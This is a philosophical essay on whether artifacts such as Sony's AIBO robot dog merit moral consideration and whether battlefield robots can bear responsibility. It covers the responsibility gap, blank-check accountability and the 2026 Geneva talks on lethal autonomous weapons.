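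Parthemore and Whitby avoid this dispute. In the conference version, they say that their argument does not depend on whether abusing AIBOs leads to abusing dogs. Readers have still associated them with Kant. Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) recommends their 2014 article in a note on Kant's indirect duties, and Bryson's *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016) cites it for the view that mistreating something human-like might lead us to treat humans or animals worse. This is not their argument, unless they changed their minds between the two versions.

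If its empirical claim is true, Kant's argument explains why the kick matters, because sooner or later it leads to harm to people. Parthemore and Whitby's argument doesn't depend on that claim, so they need another explanation, and they offer little beyond the robot's resemblance to a real dog.

### As if it were an agent or a patient?

According to the AIBO argument, an artifact must meet all the demanding conditions on moral agency to be responsible for its actions, but it can have a claim to our restraint just by resembling, in the right way, something that matters morally. It need not be responsible, conscious or even alive.

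The AIBO is not a moral patient just because it can be wrong to kick it. Parthemore and Whitby never call it one in the conference version, and they do not say to whom a person owes the duty not to kick it. Some duties concern a thing but are not owed to it, such as the duty not to vandalize a grave. Parthemore and Whitby's position makes most sense if the duty not to kick the AIBO is like that.

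Their definition of the moral stance is harder to defend, since by their own standards a dog is not a moral agent. Kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, whether or not the dog is responsible for its actions. If an AIBO should get some of the consideration due to a dog, people should treat it as if it were a moral *patient*, rather than an agent they could blame for knocking over a vase.

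Critics do not seem to have raised this problem. Parthemore and Whitby come close to noticing it in the conclusion of the conference version, where they extend the moral stance to artifacts that resemble either moral agents or things "one would otherwise take a moral stance toward". This wording covers robot dogs, because they resemble living dogs. But if the moral stance still means treating something as if it were a moral agent, people would have to treat living dogs that way too. The abstract of the 2014 article keeps the phrase "as if they were moral agents" and does not mention moral patients.

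Responsibility is not what makes hitting people wrong either, since it is no less wrong to hit an infant than an adult. Human-like robots therefore don't fit the phrase any better, even though the people they resemble are moral agents. The simplest repair is to distinguish showing an artifact some of the consideration due to a moral patient from treating it as a candidate for blame. Parthemore and Whitby could then recommend the first for the AIBO without encouraging the second.

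### Suffering, purposes and relationships

Most writers who think an artifact could have a moral claim base the claim on more than resemblance, either on something about the artifact or on people's dealings with it. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) closely ties a being's status as a moral patient to whether it can consciously feel satisfaction or suffering. He imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress whenever its owner punishes it for bad weeding. As a realist, Torrance thinks there is a fact about whether the gardener suffers, and that a whole society could get it wrong. People might waste resources protecting machines that feel nothing, or ignore machines that are in pain.

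If an AIBO feels nothing, a realist like Torrance has no reason to think that a kick wrongs it. His view is compatible with Parthemore and Whitby's claim, as long as their claim is about a wrong that has no victim. But his view makes their claim look minor. If someone could save either an AIBO or a living dog from a fire, the AIBO's resemblance to the dog should count for almost nothing.

Basl considers whether machines could have interests without consciousness. He distinguishes psychological interests, which depend on attitudes such as liking or minding something, from "teleo" interests, which come from having parts organized toward an end. Acid is bad for a maple tree, even though the tree feels nothing, because it interferes with the tree's growth and survival. A machine's parts also have ends. A designer chose those ends, but Basl doesn't think this disqualifies them, since early humans'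 intentions helped shape modern dogs, and dogs still have interests of their own. He argues that if plants have teleo interests, machines do too.

Basl nevertheless thinks people can ignore these interests in practice. He imagines biologists who grow a million trees and then destroy them to learn about the origins of plant life. He thinks this is permissible if it has no other bad effects, so one legitimate psychological interest outweighs even a great many teleo interests. He sees no more evidence of psychological interests in current machines than in toasters or corkscrews. If machines did have them, he argues, nobody would know what they were, so nobody could have a duty to respect them.

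Teleo interests would not help Parthemore and Whitby anyway. A kick that breaks an AIBO's leg stops it from walking, but a kick that breaks a laptop's screen also defeats the laptop's purpose. Teleo interests therefore don't explain why the two machines differ, which is what Parthemore and Whitby needed to explain. A robot dog built to be kicked would even be serving its purpose when someone kicked it. Parthemore and Whitby also agree with Zlatev that goals set by a designer do not give a system values of its own.

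Relational accounts are closer to Parthemore and Whitby's view. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue, in different ways, that moral status depends on social relations rather than on properties one could find by examining the machine. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, turn this idea into a framework called RELATE. They argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is conscious, so a rule that requires verification will exclude every current system, however deeply people become involved with it. Under RELATE, a system instead receives a graduated standing based on the relationships people have with it. They also propose "relational impact assessments" for products such as companion chatbots. They do not claim that any current system is conscious.

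Parthemore and Whitby give most weight to the AIBO's relationship with its owner, so they might welcome some of this. But RELATE starts from the relationships people actually form, whereas they appeal to a relationship that people could be expected to have, and only because it resembles one with a dog. On their view, an AIBO still in its box would qualify, but a beloved laptop would not.

The main examples in *Alignment Is Not Enough* do not show that a chatbot itself has a moral claim. When the company behind the companion app Replika changed its chatbots' personalities, some users' mental health got worse. That harm to users is a good reason to regulate the company. Torrance could add that a system may be suffering even if nobody can tell whether it is, and that people's attachment to it is poor evidence either way.

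### Bryson's objection

Bryson thinks it is a mistake to try to discover whether a machine has moral status. People make both their ethical systems and their robots, so they decide whether a robot becomes a moral patient. She grants that a society can treat an artifact as a patient, and says that many already do so with particular books and flags. But she asks who would benefit from doing the same with robots. A customer might spend money her children need on a robot, or citizens might blame a robot for deaths that were a politician's fault. Since designers can avoid building machines that suffer or compete with us for status, she concludes that they should not build machines that we would have obligations to.

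Bryson says the argument she attributes to Parthemore and Whitby is the best she knows against her position. She answers it with the British Principles of Robotics, under which robots should not have a deceptive appearance and people should be able to inspect how they work. She thinks that healthy adults could then enjoy a robot as they enjoy a fictional character or a plush toy, while knowing that it is not a moral patient.

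This answer is aimed at the Kantian argument, and it works less well against Parthemore and Whitby's own. Kismet's visitors knew about the tricks and responded anyway. An owner who understands every line of her AIBO's code may still see a dog when it limps. Knowing how the robot works keeps her from being deceived about what it is, but it doesn't remove the resemblance that Parthemore and Whitby base their claim on.

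Bryson could reply that this is a reason to distrust the response. She points out that people extend moral concern even to plush toys, and warns that anyone selling robots can exploit such intuitions. This is a serious problem for an argument that depends mainly on a robot's role. If the argument is right, Sony's decision to market the AIBO as a companion could create moral duties for strangers.

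Parthemore and Whitby can accept much of this, because they say how people should treat a robot that resembles a dog without claiming that anyone should make one. They could agree with Bryson that companies should build fewer such robots and still object to kicking the AIBOs already in people's homes.

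## Why military robots should not be blamed

Parthemore and Whitby worry that people will fail to take the moral stance toward the AIBO when they should, but they have the opposite worry about military robots. In the conference version of their paper, they argue that people are tempted to treat battlefield robots such as the Predator and Reaper drones as moral agents, and that they should refuse to. If a drone kills the wrong people and the public half believes it made the decision, the people who built it, launched it and gave the orders can escape some of the blame.

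### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" is part of the trouble. When philosophers call an agent autonomous, they often assume that it is aware of itself and thinks with sophisticated concepts, which are two of the paper's five requirements for moral agency. Robot builders may mean only that the machine is under little or no direct human control at that moment. A drone that flies home after losing its radio link is autonomous in the builders' sense, even if it understands nothing about the war. Parthemore and Whitby call the military use of the word unclear at best and possibly "duplicitous".

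Armies have been reducing direct human control for some time. They have gone from speaking of a "man in the loop", who approves each attack, to a "man on the loop", who watches and can step in. Automated weapons are often cheaper than soldiers and, by some measures, more reliable. In 2012, at least forty countries were developing military robots.

Parthemore and Whitby care more about how the robots appear than about the word. They think people react emotionally to battlefield robots much as they did to Kismet. A machine that circles a village, picks out a house and fires at it looks very much as if it has made a decision.

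### Twelve dead civilians

Suppose an "autonomous" battlefield robot malfunctions and kills a dozen civilians. Parthemore and Whitby argue that the robot is clearly not responsible, because neither present robots nor any in the near future can make the right sort of decision. They admit that it can be hard to trace the robot's action back to a responsible person. Perhaps the robot classified farm tools as rifles. An engineer chose its sensor, a company tested it only in open desert, an officer sent it to a village anyway, and the operator was watching another screen. Each of these people can blame the others or the robot.

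Careless reporting makes it easier to blame the robot. The headline "killed by a drone" mentions nobody who did the killing. Parthemore and Whitby prefer "killed by a US soldier using a drone", which mentions at least one person, though it still leaves out the officer who gave the order and the company that sold the machine.

Parthemore and Whitby want people to resist giving the robot even a small share of the responsibility. They also want everyone involved to settle, ideally in advance, how to divide responsibility among the operator, the manufacturer, battlefield commanders and those higher up. For example, an agreement might make the manufacturer answerable for sensor errors in conditions it had tested, and the commander for using the robot in other conditions. The commander would then have a good reason to ask about the tests before using the robot.

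When Whitby and Parthemore wrote the conference paper, Whitby was also preparing a policy document for the British Computer Society, a professional body. The document condemned using computers as an excuse for human failings. A bank clerk who says "the computer" turned down a loan is making much the same excuse as an officer who says the drone chose the target.

### The responsibility gap

Parthemore and Whitby go straight from claiming that the robot is not responsible to asking how to divide responsibility among people, which assumes that people bear some responsibility. In 2004, Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in an article about machines that learn. People normally blame someone for an outcome only if she had some control over it and could have foreseen it. If a machine changes its behavior after it leaves the factory, its makers and operators may have been unable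 to control or foresee the outcome.

Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2012), a paper from the same symposium as Parthemore and Whitby's, Champagne and Tonkens describe his example of a robot attacking a platoon that is clearly surrendering. The robot acts on its own beliefs and values, which nobody programmed or could have predicted. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer. He thinks blaming the robot would be pointless, because punishment should make a wrongdoer suffer and the robot cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not use such robots, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for what happens in it.

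Sparrow's argument covers very few machines. Champagne and Tonkens point out that it did not apply to any military robot then in existence, since people had written the programs and switched the robots on. Parthemore and Whitby are talking about present and immediately foreseeable robots, so they can accept everything Sparrow says. They might also doubt that a robot could have its own values but be unable to suffer, as his does. By their standards, a machine with its own values would have to be alive, and a living machine with beliefs and desires might be able to suffer.

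Matthias's problem is harder to set aside because it requires only a robot that has learned something nobody expected. Suppose the robot in the village had learned from earlier missions that people who run are usually fighters, and the twelve civilians ran. Parthemore and Whitby quote Bryson's remark that it matters little for society whether machines can learn while they act if we let each other shift our responsibility onto them. That is a good reason not to blame the robot, but it does not show that any person deserves the blame.

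### A blank check

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think he overlooked a way to arrange it. A person of very high rank, such as a president or a general, could accept "blank check" responsibility for everything the army's autonomous robots do, including things she neither ordered nor foresaw. She would have to accept it to hold the office, and her acceptance alone would make her responsible for any killing by the robots. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a scapegoat who has consented, and to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for his officers as part of the job. She would also get the credit if the robots behaved well.

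They do not endorse the use of these weapons, and they hope the blank check would discourage it. A president who could spend the rest of her life in jail for a massacre will want to be very sure of the robots before she deploys them. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not deploy them.

Champagne and Tonkens have reservations about Ronald Arkin's "responsibility advisor", a component that would tell a commander before a mission what she will be responsible for. They think it avoids Sparrow's problem by limiting the robot's freedom to choose its own ends. But Parthemore and Whitby have no interest in preserving that freedom, and the advisor is close to the explicit advance warning they recommend.

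An advance agreement can close the gap if the problem is that nobody will have to answer to the victims' families or go to prison, but not if the problem is that nobody deserves blame. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence may know exactly what she is agreeing to, but her consent does not make her guilty of his crime. The comparison with a captain is limited because a captain can train and discipline his officers.

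A simpler argument covers many of the worrying cases. A president who deploys robots knowing that nobody can predict what they will do has already done something wrong, whether or not she has signed anything. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know whom it would bite. But civilian deaths might be nobody's fault if a robot caused them in a way nobody could have foreseen, after the army had tested its robots for years, found that they made fewer mistakes than soldiers, and used them carefully.

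Parthemore and Whitby's division of responsibility has the same limit. If five parties share responsibility and all did their jobs properly, there may be nobody to blame. Still, their scheme seems fairer than the blank check, because it holds people responsible for failures they could have done something about. Their main claim also holds even when no person is to blame, since the robot does not become responsible just because nobody else is.

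### Could the robot be responsible after all?

Tigard is more willing to hold machines responsible. As Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, he uses David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. Actions are attributable to an agent when they express its character. An agent is answerable for what reflects its judgments about what is worth doing, and accountable for how much regard it shows others. It can be responsible in one way but not another. If the robot had fired at running figures on every mission, one could call the killings characteristic of it without claiming that it despised the villagers.

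Tigard admits that this falls short of the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), a reply to criticism from Champagne, he adds that AI systems are too unlike us to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He locates responsibility mainly in the practices of human communities, which now contain artificial agents. So he disagrees with Parthemore and Whitby less than one might expect. They would probably still object to his weaker senses of responsibility on practical grounds, because investigators who called the killings characteristic of the robot might forget to ask why the army kept using it.

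Gogoshin goes further and argues that a robot that reliably follows moral rules could be morally responsible. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, so the man is more likely to keep his next promise. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never resented it, so the resentment is not itself the moral reason to keep it. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise directly shape only behavior and cannot reliably reveal the reasons behind it. If these practices require only good behavior from people, good behavior should be enough for robots too. Gogoshin distinguishes such responsibility from full moral autonomy and does not claim that it would entitle a robot to all the rights of other members of the moral community.

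This seriously challenges Parthemore and Whitby's insistence on acting for the right reasons, but blame seems more concerned with inner states than Gogoshin allows. If one driver runs over a pedestrian by accident and another does it on purpose, the result is the same, yet people blame the second far more. They want to know what each driver intended, even though they have to infer it from behavior.

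Gogoshin's account also gives little reason to blame the robot in the village. A robot qualifies by reliably following the rules, and shooting civilians is strong evidence that it does not. The villagers' resentment wouldn't teach it anything either, because it can't feel hurt by their resentment. Engineers would have to change its software, which they can do without blaming it.

### Delegated agency

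Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, defends a position close to Parthemore and Whitby's but does not require moral agents to be alive. He describes "artificial agency" as behavior that looks goal-directed but comes from programming or training. It becomes "delegated agency" when people authorize it for a purpose and set its limits. He argues that moral agency also requires intentions, an understanding of norms, and accountability, which artificial systems lack. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who design the systems and delegate authority to them.

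Radanliev develops the idea through old stories about artificial protectors, such as Talos, the guardian in Greek myth with one vulnerable spot, and the golem of Jewish folklore, which people could override. For each, he asks what authority people gave the protector, how they could stop it, and where things went wrong. An inquiry into the twelve deaths could usefully ask the same questions. But identifying who gave the robot its authority does not prove that person was at fault. Radanliev recognizes that opacity and limited control make responsibility harder to assign, and his account does not resolve Matthias's hardest cases.

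### A dog-shaped military robot

Parthemore and Whitby treat robot dogs and battlefield robots as separate groups, partly because they think battlefield robots do not resemble animals. Suppose an army has a four-legged robot that patrols with a squad, follows its handler and carries a rifle. It looks and moves like a dog and does much of the work of an army dog, so it has all three kinds of moral resemblance. By the AIBO argument, it would be wrong for a soldier to kick it. It would also be wrong to blame the robot if it shot civilians.

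A robot can make moral claims on soldiers without being open to blame, just as a living dog can. But Parthemore and Whitby make both the claims and the blame depend on one "moral stance", so they would have to tell the soldiers both to take this stance toward the robot and not to take it.

Parthemore and Whitby's definition of the moral stance includes the words "in some limited way", so they could tell the soldiers to take the stance when tempted to kick the robot and drop it when tempted to blame it. But the soldiers could not work out from the idea of a moral stance when to take it and when to drop it, unless they already distinguished restraint from blame.

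In practice, it may be hard to accept that a robot has moral claims on us without also treating it as a moral agent. Soldiers who have grown fond of a robot might say that it "panicked", and find that easier to accept than blaming their own officer. An army that wanted to keep responsibility clear would have some reason not to make its weapons look like dogs, since this could encourage soldiers to grow attached to them.

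### The Geneva decision

On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant.

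The decision starts a process, with the rules to be set later. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that a group of government experts had agreed on the basic elements on September 4. In an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts wrote that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". They also required states to ensure individual accountability, including by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. At the September session, one delegation still supported the accountability provision, according to a UN transcript.

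The experts' rule matches Parthemore and Whitby's conclusion but leaves out their reasons. The experts did not mention life, concepts or self-awareness, so a government could accept the rule whatever it thought about machine minds. They used "autonomous" as robot builders do, for a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They left it to existing law to divide responsibility among operators, manufacturers and commanders, whereas Parthemore and Whitby wanted people to spell out that division.

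The 2025 draft deals with the responsibility gap mainly by trying to prevent it. It prohibits anyone from using an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. A robot that learned in the field to fire at running people would probably violate the second rule.

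Governments and campaigners disagree about how much control people must have over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Türkiye, in a UN transcript from September, understood the references to control as neither creating new legal standards nor requiring constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a commander could remain legally responsible for a weapon that nobody could stop when it fired. Whether she also deserved blame would depend on what she knew when she sent it out.
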